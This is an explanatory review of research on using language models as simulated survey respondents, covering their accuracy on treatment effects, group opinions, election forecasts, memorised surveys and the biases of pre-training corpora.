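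Hou and Wang looked at how often GPT-4 exaggerates, as distinct from how much. They took 1,678 comparisons from the 70 survey experiments and another 578 effects from an archive of psychology and management experiments, in which Cui, Li and Zhou had given models the same written scenarios as people. They counted how often GPT-4's effect was larger in absolute value than the human one, giving each experiment equal weight in the survey archive and each original paper equal weight in the scenario archive. The results were:

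| Archive | GPT-4's effect larger | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology and management scenarios | 68.4% | 60.1% to 76.1% |
| American survey experiments | 52.9% | 44.7% to 61.0% |

For the survey experiments, the interval includes 50%, so GPT-4 may have overestimated and underestimated equally often. Its predicted effects could still be too large overall, because the count ignores the size of each error. Hou and Wang took the median difference within each survey experiment, and the middle half of those medians ranged from 1.0 percentage points too small to 2.5 points too large. Halving every prediction would therefore be a poor correction for any single study, even if it were about right on average.

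Ranking the options also doesn't show whether any of them works. Hullman and colleagues report that in the study by Cui, Li and Zhou, simulations found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human samples had not, depending on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) is more positive, finding that models can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not reliably its size or how it varies across groups. Part of the difficulty is that significance depends on sample size, and researchers can add simulated respondents so cheaply that a trivial difference can easily become significant.

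Choosing different messages for different groups is harder still, because it depends on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. According to Hou and Wang, the three models in the scenario study reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. So the agency has better grounds for picking one message for everyone than for tailoring messages to groups.

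### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Validating a simulator on ordinary survey answers, which are plentiful, does not show that it can estimate what an intervention would do, because errors cancel or add up between two conditions just as they do between two groups. If a simulator overstates support for a policy by 12 points, both among people who read a leaflet and among people who did not, its estimate of the leaflet's effect is exactly right. A simulator that is 3 points too high for the readers and 3 points too low for the others is off by 6 points on the effect, even though its estimates of support are much more accurate.

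Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their main data came from a climate experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. One intervention gave participants information on the scientific consensus, and another had them write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees (0 to 8) that a participant's work on a task would plant. Li and Ji rescaled all three measures to run from 0 to 100.

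Li and Ji built a persona for each participant from their demographics, household possessions, politics and estimate of the scientific consensus. If the participant had received an intervention, they added its text. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then predicted each person's answers. Li and Ji also fitted two baselines for comparison, an ordinary linear regression and a LASSO regression, which shrinks weak predictors towards zero.

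| | Language models | Statistical baselines | Ratio of average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in individual answers (points) | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| Error in treatment effects (points) | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The models predicted answers nearly as well as the baseline regressions, but their errors in the effects were 2.10 times as large. The regressions had an advantage, because Li and Ji fitted them separately in each condition, using the observed outcomes of people who had received that intervention. Nobody could fit such a regression before running the experiment, which is when a simulation would be most useful. The comparison therefore shows that similar accuracy on answers can go with very different accuracy on effects, but not that a regression could replace the simulation.

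The results on choosing prompts are more damaging for the usual practice, because a researcher choosing by answer error would have picked the prompt that usually made estimates of the intervention's effect worse. Li and Ji selected two prompting strategies using only people from the control group, as a researcher would before an intervention had been tried. One showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. It gave the lowest answer error for all three models but increased the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of action, the effect error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The other strategy had the model infer a person's values, beliefs and norms before answering. It reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations and brought the overall effect error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, though its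 results on answer error were mixed.

Simulated effects were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.10. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 62 countries and 12 conditions, an average country had only about 80 people per condition. The human estimates of the effects are therefore noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 people in total, also showed no consistent relationship.

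Matching the joint distribution of answers would not have solved the problem either. Among the real participants, belief and action correlated at only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values and norms, which estimated effects best but most distorted the relationship between belief and action.

Li and Ji tested small models that were already old when the study appeared and had not been fine-tuned for the task, and all three experiments were about climate change. Larger models may estimate effects better, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments. Even then, realistic answers would not show that the simulated effects are accurate, which would need separate evidence. Li and Ji recommend checking simulated effects against real experiments, or at least a small human pilot, and otherwise using them only to help choose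 what to test in human studies.

### What people say and what they do

People can say in a survey that they would buy an electric car without having to spend anything, and human surveys often overstate what people will pay or do. A simulator that matched those surveys perfectly would reproduce the overstatement. Kutzner and colleagues conclude that most commercial validation tests the wrong thing, because clients want to anticipate behaviour and the tests compare simulated answers with survey answers.

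The paper's alternative is a framework with observed behaviour as its one criterion, four diagnostic levels for locating failures, and a separate comparison for experiments. The paper's example is an electricity tariff meant to move electric-car charging to hours when renewable power is plentiful.

| Level | What should match | In the tariff example |
|---|---|---|
| C: behaviour | What people in each group do | Charging start times from meter data |
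| L0: location | Averages and shares | Share of households already charging in the target hours |
| L1: dispersion | Spread within each group | Spread of start times |
| L2: response process | Consistency, and reactions to wording, order and format | Not part of the example |
| L3: structure | Relationships between variables | Link between household traits and start times |
| E: experiments | Effects of an intervention | Direction and size of the tariff's effect |

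A simulator can fail some of these levels by being more consistent than people are. In one experiment that the paper cites, people rated their life in general and one particular area of it. The correlation between the two ratings was about 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. A simulator that gave the same correlation in both orders would fail at L2 because it would miss this effect of question order.

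In this scheme, exploratory use requires L0 to L2 for each relevant group. Substitutive use also requires L3 across the groups being compared, a match on known experimental effects, and some human data for correcting the results. Predictive use and any use that divides resources among groups require C. The simulator must predict behaviour at least as well as simple baselines, such as the known rate of the behaviour in each demographic group. Kutzner and colleagues know of no behavioural tests of simulated samples outside laboratory tasks and economic games. If their standard is right, hardly any commercial forecast of purchases or policy uptake has the evidence it needs.

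Four of the seven authors work for Artificial Societies, a simulation company in London. The standard is stricter than one might expect from such a company, though a company can also benefit from setting the standard its competitors will have to meet.

The requirement for exploratory use seems too strict. A simulation with wrong averages is still useful if it suggests a hypothesis nobody had considered and someone then tests that hypothesis on people. The case for C is much stronger, but it applies only where behaviour is the target. Kutzner and colleagues accept that self-reports are the right benchmark for questions about opinion or experience. A newspaper that wants to know how many people support a tax needs a simulation that matches their answers, however they later vote.

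Matching people's answers can also help predict their behaviour if we know how the two are related. Suppose a company has learned from past launches that half of the customers who say they will buy a product do so. It can apply the same correction to simulated customers, but only if they say yes as often as real ones would. The correction is also less likely to work for simulated individuals if the model links attitudes to actions too tightly, as Li and Ji's models did. Kutzner and colleagues point out that people often fail to claim a benefit because they don't know it exists or can't manage the application, so a model that can't imitate those difficulties will predict too many claims, especially in the groups that face them most.

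### Whether to reproduce prejudice

Real populations hold prejudices, and a simulator that matches their answers will reproduce them. If 20% of a city's residents would object to a neighbour of another religion, an accurate simulated sample would contain the same share of such answers. Many people would find those answers objectionable in the output of an AI system.

Reporting how many people hold a view does not endorse it. Pollsters regularly report prejudiced answers, and would mislead the public if they removed them. If the city used a simulator that wrongly put the figure at 5%, it might conclude that it had little need to act against housing discrimination. That error would harm the targets of the prejudice, so concern for them is a reason to want an accurate figure.

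The objection has more force against an assistant, which speaks to a user in its own voice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect a diversity of views. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable responses to a question. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model, which is what a simulator is meant to be, gives each answer as often as a target population does.

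Distributional pluralism would often be a bad aim for an assistant. If 20% of a population believes that members of some religion make bad neighbours, a user who asks whether they do should not have a 20% chance of being told yes. An Overton-pluralistic assistant could leave out that answer as unreasonable, but a simulator that left it out would misrepresent how common the view is. Success at one of these aims is also poor evidence of success at another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that naming a group in the prompt may change a model's answers without making them represent that group faithfully.

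This separation is less clear in practice, because the same model is often used for both jobs, and someone who wants hateful text can ask for it in the voice of a persona. That is a good reason to limit what a simulator writes and who may use it. A housing survey needs the share of residents who would object to the neighbour, and a model can give that as a number or a choice among fixed options without writing a tirade. Researchers who study the language of prejudice may also need the text, but they can work with it under restricted access.

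Accurate simulations can also be dangerous. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to pick the most effective ones from an existing set. Someone planning a disinformation campaign only needs the model to rank the posts correctly, and the evidence for a match is most encouraging for rankings.

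## How closely current simulators match real people

The best language models of late 2026 estimate a country's answers to a survey question about as accurately as a poll of 20 to 50 randomly chosen people would. This figure is an average from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested sixteen models from six developers. Accuracy varies a great deal between countries, groups and questions.

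### Accuracy counted in people

A pollster who learns that a simulator has an error of 0.02 on some distance still doesn't know how many interviews it could save. Bang and colleagues instead work out how many randomly chosen people would do equally well. If a share *θ*ₖ of the population would choose option *k*, one random person's answer has a total variance of

*V* = Σ *θ*ₖ(1 − *θ*ₖ),

and the answer shares from *n* random people have an expected squared error of *V*/*n*, summed over the options. Let *G* be the simulator's squared error, summed the same way. With both quantities averaged over many questions, the simulator is worth *r* respondents if *G* = *V*/*r*, so

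*r* = *V*/*G*.

For a question that splits a population 60 to 40, *V* is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A simulator that is typically off by 10 points on each option has *G* = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so it is as accurate as a random sample of *V*/*G* = 24 people. Halving its error would raise that number to 96.

The same number shows how much the simulator adds to a real poll. With the best weighting, *n* independent respondents plus a simulator worth *r* respondents are as good as *n* + *r* respondents. A simulator worth 24 respondents makes a poll of 20 people as good as a poll of 44, but it makes a poll of 1,000 only as good as a poll of 1,024.

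Most of the models gave the percentage of a described population that would choose each option, without searching the web. For the three smallest, the team used token probabilities instead. Seven large survey programmes supplied 961 of the questions and had published their results before the models' training ended. Another 250 questions came from nine pollsters in nine countries, who surveyed people between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all the models had been trained.

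On the older questions, the five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, were worth 6 to 8 respondents, GPT-6 Astra was worth 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. Giving every option an equal share was worth 4, and using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any open model. On the new polls, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents and ranked in nearly the same order.

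Models are getting better at matching real people. Three successive versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, were worth 22, 26 and 32 respondents on the new polls. Claude Fable 5.2's lead on those polls may be partly due to more recent training data, since the self-reported training cutoffs were June 2026 for the Claude models and no later than August 2025 for the GPT models.

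The averages also understate how well the best model usually does. On the median older question, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 59 people would be. But the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error, and someone with a single question usually can't tell in advance whether it is one of them.

Asking the models to play individual people did not help. When the team averaged the answers of sixteen personas instead of asking for percentages directly, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents instead of 23, and GPT-6.1 Sol 16 instead of 20. Sixteen personas is a small panel, so this is weak evidence about the large simulated samples that companies sell. But it suggests that a client who wants one national percentage could ask the model for it directly.

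An earlier poll often estimates current opinion better than a language model does. For 44 questions that one American poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result estimated the later one about as accurately as a survey of 286 people would. Models that were not given the earlier result were only as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86 people.

### Surveys the models have already read

Survey organisations publish their results, and news sites and papers repeat them, so the tables can end up in a pre-training corpus. A model that has memorised a table can reproduce the right percentages even if it can't infer what people think about anything else. A test on published surveys therefore measures a mixture of recall and inference, whereas a company that wants to predict reactions to a new product needs inference.

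Scores on the seven older programmes differ so much that memorisation probably explains part of the gap:

| Survey programme | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 345 | 56 | 7 |
| OpinionQA (United States) | 79 | 38 | 3 |
| European Social Survey | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| International Social Survey Programme | 27 | 25 | 5 |
| Afrobarometer | 17 | 16 | 4 |
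| Latinobarómetro | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 13 | 12 | 4 |

On the General Social Survey, the model was worth 345 respondents, though that figure rests on only 21 questions. The survey is among the most cited in American social science, and Bang and colleagues read the score as a sign of possible memorisation. On new polls of Americans, the same model was worth 54 respondents. A researcher who validated it on the General Social Survey and then used it for a new question would have expected it to be worth about six times as many respondents as it was.

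Testing a model on polls conducted after its training prevents it from recalling the exact results, but it can still recall earlier results for the same questions. In the weekly American poll, the best simulator was as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report, and 28 on questions that appeared once. This advantage helps a user who wants to know the president's approval rating, but it doesn't carry over to questions nobody has asked before, where a simulator would save the most work.

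In the bottom rows of the table, which cover populations with little text online, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents, and the smallest, OLMo 3 7B, did no better than equal shares on Latinobarómetro. The models may have seen less text by and about people in these countries, or they may have memorised fewer of their survey results. The new polls can't show which, because they come from the United States, Canada, Australia and six European countries. GPT-6 Astra was worth 44 respondents on the American polls and 27 on the others, an advantage that memorised results cannot explain. There is no comparable test on new questions for Africans and Latin Americans, for whom real surveys are scarcer.

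### Sixteen models, mostly the same errors

Combining sixteen models with the best non-negative weights was worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. Individually, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents each. If their errors had been unrelated, averaging would have cancelled much of the error, and the combination would have been worth the sum of the individual values, 207 respondents.

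Averaging two models adds little because their errors are correlated. For two equally good models with error correlation *ρ*, averaging multiplies the worth of one by 2/(1 + *ρ*). Two models worth 20 each would be worth 40 together if *ρ* were 0, but only about 22 if it were 0.8. GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations between 0.68 and 0.81. Across all 120 pairs, adding the second model improved on the stronger one by a median of 2.7%, about as much as running the same model twice.

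When several models agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. The two best models' estimates were closer to each other (an average squared distance of 0.011) than to the real shares (0.028 and 0.031). When the best model missed a share by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Averaging polls helps because pollsters recruit different people and make different choices about weighting and question wording, so they share only some of their errors. The poll-tracking site 50+1 gives this as a reason for leaving "synthetic polls" out of its averages. Adding ten synthetic polls would make an average look more certain without providing much new information.

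### Groups within a country

For groups, Bang and colleagues used 246 questions from the weekly poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, which reports results for twenty demographic and political groups of Americans. The GPT and Claude models matched a group's answers about as well as a random sample of 6 to 27 of its members would. Using the national result for every group would do as well as a sample of 15, so several of the models did worse than a method that ignores group differences.

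Putting the real national result in the prompt raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 group respondents to 163, and all eleven GPT and Claude models then predicted group opinion better than the national result alone did. Simple arithmetic can produce most of this improvement, because a model's error is often similar across groups. Suppose 40% of all adults and 55% of young adults support a policy, while the model predicts 50% and 63%. Its estimates are 10 points too high for all adults and 8 points too high for young adults. Adding its predicted gap of 13 points to the true national figure gives 53% for young adults, only 2 points off. This correction alone raised Claude Fable 5.2 to 116, less than the 163 it reached with the national result in the prompt.

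This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone studying small groups, but it requires a good human poll to start from, and that poll will usually include some members of the group already. In a sample of 1,500, a group that makes up 11% of the population has about 165 respondents, so a simulator worth 163 respondents would at best double that number. The test also used groups that American pollsters report every week. It did not cover any linguistic minority, or any religious community that no poll reports separately.

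*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports more negative results. The study prompted three leading models with personas and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. It defined groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' group-specific answers were less accurate than simply using the survey's average answer for every group. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other groups.

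The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bang and colleagues included parties, ideologies and 2024 voters among their groups, and the national average is a poor guess for Republicans or Democrats. For broad groups such as men and women, the national average was as accurate as a survey of 179 people from the group, while the best unaided simulator was as accurate as a survey of 34. Ratto's groups are all demographic, and many probably differ from the national average by only a few points on most questions. A simulator has to be very accurate to improve on the average when the difference is that small.

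Studies also disagree about whether models make groups too different or too similar. Smith reports that the digital twins in Pew Research Center's trial exaggerated differences between groups, while other researchers have found that models understate them. According to Ratto, models understate differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and they rarely reproduce which groups differ most. On particular questions, the models erased real differences in access to services and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. If Ratto is right, no single correction, such as shrinking every gap by a third, will fix a simulated sample.

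Ratto also found that different models sometimes distort the same group in different ways on the same question. This is compatible with the shared errors above, which were in national totals. Models can all overstate a country's support for a policy even if the excess comes from a different group in each model.

Recht has asked why anyone should trust Pew's human panel over the simulation when the two disagree. The question is fair, since few people agree to join such panels. Nonresponse could plausibly explain a difference of a few points. It is a much less plausible explanation when the simulation's answers are almost unanimous and the panel's are divided, because the panel would have to have recruited many dissenters from a population with very few.

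### A test against election results

Election results can test a simulator without relying on a survey panel. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 competitive races, which the firm finalized five weeks before the vote. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed table of population types, calibrated to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. It then used GPT-6 Sol to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

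| | Simulation | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the two-party margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result. But it used a current model and published the comparison in a form others can check against the vote, and the polls' own error was too large to make its industry look good. The comparison used preliminary returns.

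Nearly two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's larger lean. With each method's average lean removed, the typical error would be about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. The lean may have arisen because Verasight tied the personas to how people voted in 2024, and opinion had moved since. Fourteen races on one day are also a small test, since misjudging the national mood affects all of them, and a difference of one correctly predicted winner means very little. The figures support Verasight's claim that the simulation did not beat the polls, but they don't show that it would lose by a similar margin in another election, or that a stronger model would. On the new polls in Bang and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Sol's answers were worth about half as many respondents as Claude Fable 5.2's.

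Without using any polls of these races, the method had a typical error within two points of the polling averages', so it might be useful in a state where nobody has polled. It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from the language model, because the personas already reflected the 2024 result, which alone predicts much of the next one.

Verasight compared the simulation with CNN's Voter Poll for groups of voters. The simulated differences were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but were too small. The errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues found the same weakness for independents with GPT-3, and it persists in much stronger models.

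### Too little variety

The tests so far mostly concern shares and averages. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, which Yueqi Xie and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, examines patterns that social scientists usually study. Its benchmark, SSDataBench, uses four datasets that follow people over time and three that survey them once. It checks five things:

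- the distribution of each variable
- associations between pairs of variables
- predictions of an outcome from several variables
- the order of events in people's lives
- how that order relates to other traits

The models tended to reduce the variety of real people to a few simplified types. In simulated data on marriage and work, for example, too many lives would follow a standard path. Such a simulation could get the average age at marriage right and still be useless for studying people who marry twice or never.

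The finding applies to what Xie and colleagues call sparse conditioning, in which the prompt contains little information about each person. Richer profiles might work better. Training on this kind of data might also help, and the paper reports promising preliminary results from it.

Inflation expectations are a simpler example, though the models tested were older. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) describes a working paper by Dalloul and Pfeifer that compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three surveys of expectations. The models matched the average expected inflation rate to within a percentage point. But in the human surveys, 44% to 70% of respondents gave an answer more than three points from the most common one, and almost no simulated respondents did.

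In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as real respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate its feelings towards social groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the answers varied too little, and regressions on them gave wrong coefficients. The same prompt also produced significantly different results over three months. Those numbers are out of date, but a hosted model can still change without the user noticing.

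### Why studies disagree

A good part of the disagreement about simulators' accuracy comes from how familiar the test questions are. In August 2025, Verasight's first test, described in Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average errors in national shares of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, and differences for demographic subgroups that averaged 8 points. The firm later built the strongest pipeline it could. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that this pipeline came within about 2 points on presidential approval and on voting intentions for Congress, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on less familiar questions. Someone who tested it only on presidential approval could reasonably have concluded that simulation works.

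Verasight has also let other people choose the questions, which guards against picking ones that suit its case. For its *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, pollsters and market researchers submitted questions in December 2025, and Verasight put them to 2,000 American adults and to simulated versions of those adults. The simulation failed on both political and non-political questions, and the model never chose some options that real people chose.

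Companies that sell simulations report much better results. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* claims an average error of 3.3 points against published benchmarks across more than 40 studies. If its errors were distributed like sampling errors, this would match the accuracy of a survey of roughly 140 people on a question split 60 to 40. That sample size is several times the best equivalent for new polls in Bang and colleagues' test. StatSocial says its twins draw on the real behaviour of more than 150 million adults, which could help, but memorisation is also most likely with published benchmarks. For example, the study reports matching each candidate's share in the 2024 presidential election to within 0.7 points, but that election's results are widely published online. A test on questions whose answers did not yet exist would be far more convincing.

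The information in the profile also matters, though its relevance to the question matters more than its amount. Party identification makes a persona's vote easy to predict but is little help in predicting its choice of toothpaste. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that adding turnout history and an attitude question to the profiles, and using GPT-5's reasoning, did not reliably improve accuracy. In Bang and colleagues' test, real results from the same survey did help. Claude Fable 5.2's worth on the weekly poll rose from 31 respondents to 38 when the prompt included the results of three other questions, and to about 50 when it included half the survey. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped.

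Studies measure success at different levels, from national averages down to individuals. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and mentions new work by Eva Vivalt, who found that the models forecast the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. These forecasts predict an average difference between two groups, so they can be accurate even if every simulated person in a category gives the same answer.

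*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which digital twins of individual people, some built from long interviews, matched people's answers 85% and 88% as often as people repeated their own answers. For example, if people repeat their own answer 80% of the time and the twin matches it 68% of the time, the score is 68/80, or 85%. On a question where 68% of people choose the same option, always picking that option would earn the same score. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they represented.

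## How pre-training text shapes simulated opinions

Survey researchers try to count each person once, but a language model used to simulate a population is pre-trained on a corpus that weights people by how much they write. Someone who has written a thousand forum posts carries a thousand times the weight of someone who has written one, and people who write nothing online appear only in what others write about them.

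### From writers to a corpus

The imbalance builds up in stages. For a group *g*, let *p* be its share of the population, *t* the amount its average member writes online, *c* the fraction of that text that crawlers collect, and *f* the fraction of the collected text that filters keep. The group's share of the corpus is then

*p*(*g*) *t*(*g*) *c*(*g*) *f*(*g*) / Σ *p*(*h*) *t*(*h*) *c*(*h*) *f*(*h*), summed over all groups *h*.

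Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population and writes half as much per person as everyone else. Crawlers collect everyone's text equally well, but filters keep 60% of the group's text and 90% of the rest. The group then supplies 0.03/(0.03 + 0.81), or about 3.6%, of the corpus.

The amount of pre-training text varies widely by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, which Hugging Face built from the web archive Common Crawl, has over 15 trillion tokens of English text and over 3 trillion words in all other languages. At about three quarters of a word per token, English has nearly four times as much text as all other languages combined.

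Crawlers also miss pages that publishers block. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, such as the BBC and Russia's RT. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because editorially independent outlets began to block crawlers, while most controlled ones did not. The paper applies 2025 ratings of control to every year, but with the 2022 ratings the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

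State media made up less than 1% of English pages throughout, so this matters more for smaller languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly from government-controlled outlets. The share for Norwegian Nynorsk was 7.7%, but all of it came from independent public broadcasters. In these languages, a few newsrooms wrote a good part of the text a model learns from.

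Counting websites misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for long passages shared between the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public corpus, and news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. The share reached 24% among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents, or about 0.2% of the Chinese text, came from a known government or news site. Li and colleagues also found 0.2% for Chinese when they counted state-media sites in a different corpus. Counting sites therefore probably misses most of the text that originated with the state.

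### What quality filters remove

Developers discard much of what crawlers collect because spam and boilerplate make models worse, but audits have found that their filters discard some people's writing more often than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a Google corpus whose filter dropped any page containing a word from a blocklist. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues recreated GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on American high-school newspapers. It tended to rate articles higher if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters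 using website creators' descriptions of themselves. They found that some quality filters in effect selected for topic, and that filters for English could miss English from some parts of the world.

The best evidence on whether this changes a model's opinions comes from models that differ only in their training text, and it concerns stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 such models, each with a billion parameters. It measured how often each model favoured the stereotyped sentence in a pair, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Keeping only the top tenth of documents according to one quality filter raised the score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

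These effects may be mostly chance. When Yahia and colleagues tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, the models' scores on the same benchmark spanned 3.9 points. Removing Reddit from a corpus brought gender-stereotype scores closer to 50% on two benchmarks, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two. Filters have clearly removed some groups' writing disproportionately, but how much this has changed simulated opinions is still unknown.

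### From word counts to answers

Suppose a certain opening, such as "The government should spend", occurs *N* times in a corpus, and word *k* follows it *n*ₖ times. Pre-training adjusts the model's probabilities *q*ₖ to reduce the average penalty for the actual next word, which for this opening is

−Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) log *q*ₖ.

Since the probabilities must sum to one, the minimum is at *q*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*N*, the frequencies in the text. If "more" follows 300 times and "less" 100 times, a model that fits the text perfectly gives "more" a probability of 75%. But if 50 people wrote the 300 "more" sentences and 100 others wrote one "less" sentence each, only a third of the writers want more spending.

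The training text of a real model rarely contains a survey question in exactly the form a researcher will use. The model has to generalise from related text, so no simple count predicts its answer. Yahia and colleagues tested for a weaker link by asking whether a model preferred the stereotyped sentence more strongly when that sentence's words were more closely associated in the corpus. They measured association by pointwise mutual information, log[*P*(*u*, *v*)/(*P*(*u*)*P*(*v*))], which is positive when two words *u* and *v* occur near each other more often than expected by chance.

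There was no such relationship at the start of training, but from the 2,000th training step onward it was consistently positive in both model families studied. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, most of the stereotyped preference appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills, and later stages changed it little. This shows that a corpus can influence a model this early in training, but it doesn't settle how survey answers form, because an opinion on welfare or foreign policy depends on more than a pair of words.

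### Political text in six training datasets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues compared the politics of training text with the politics of models' answers. They chose three model families whose training data is public and mostly doesn't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

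| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

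Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, though about 94% or more of each dataset is neutral. The post-training sets contain less political text than the pre-training sets, but their ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances using 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They wrote each statement in six wordings, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers to get a stance between −1 and 1 on each of eight issues, including migration, welfare, and law and order. To measure the stance of the training text, they used another model to label documents as supporting or opposing each position. A dataset's stance is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where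 *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones.

Stances in the pre-training text and in the models' answers correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the OLMo 3 base model, and it rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. For Falcon 2 it was 0.88. Only Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, partly because that model often gave invalid answers. Law and order was the issue with the weakest stance in both the text and the answers.

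A correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence here, because each correlation rests on eight points and five of the seven pairs involve versions of OLMo 3. If a corpus and a model both lean left on most issues, their correlation will be high whatever the reason. The pre-training corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. At that level, a model that correlates at 0.88 with its own corpus must mathematically correlate at 0.71 or more with another model's corpus. The result therefore can't show that a model took its stances from its own training text in particular. The similarity among corpora could, however, explain why models from different developers give such similar answers. It also suggests that curation changes the strength of a corpus's stances more than their direction.

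The labels are another weak point. On a test set of news articles, the two labelling models missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, which would make the real imbalance larger than the table shows. But they also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics and are easier to recognise as neutral, but if the models mislabelled 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents, those mistakes would make up about a third of everything they marked as political.

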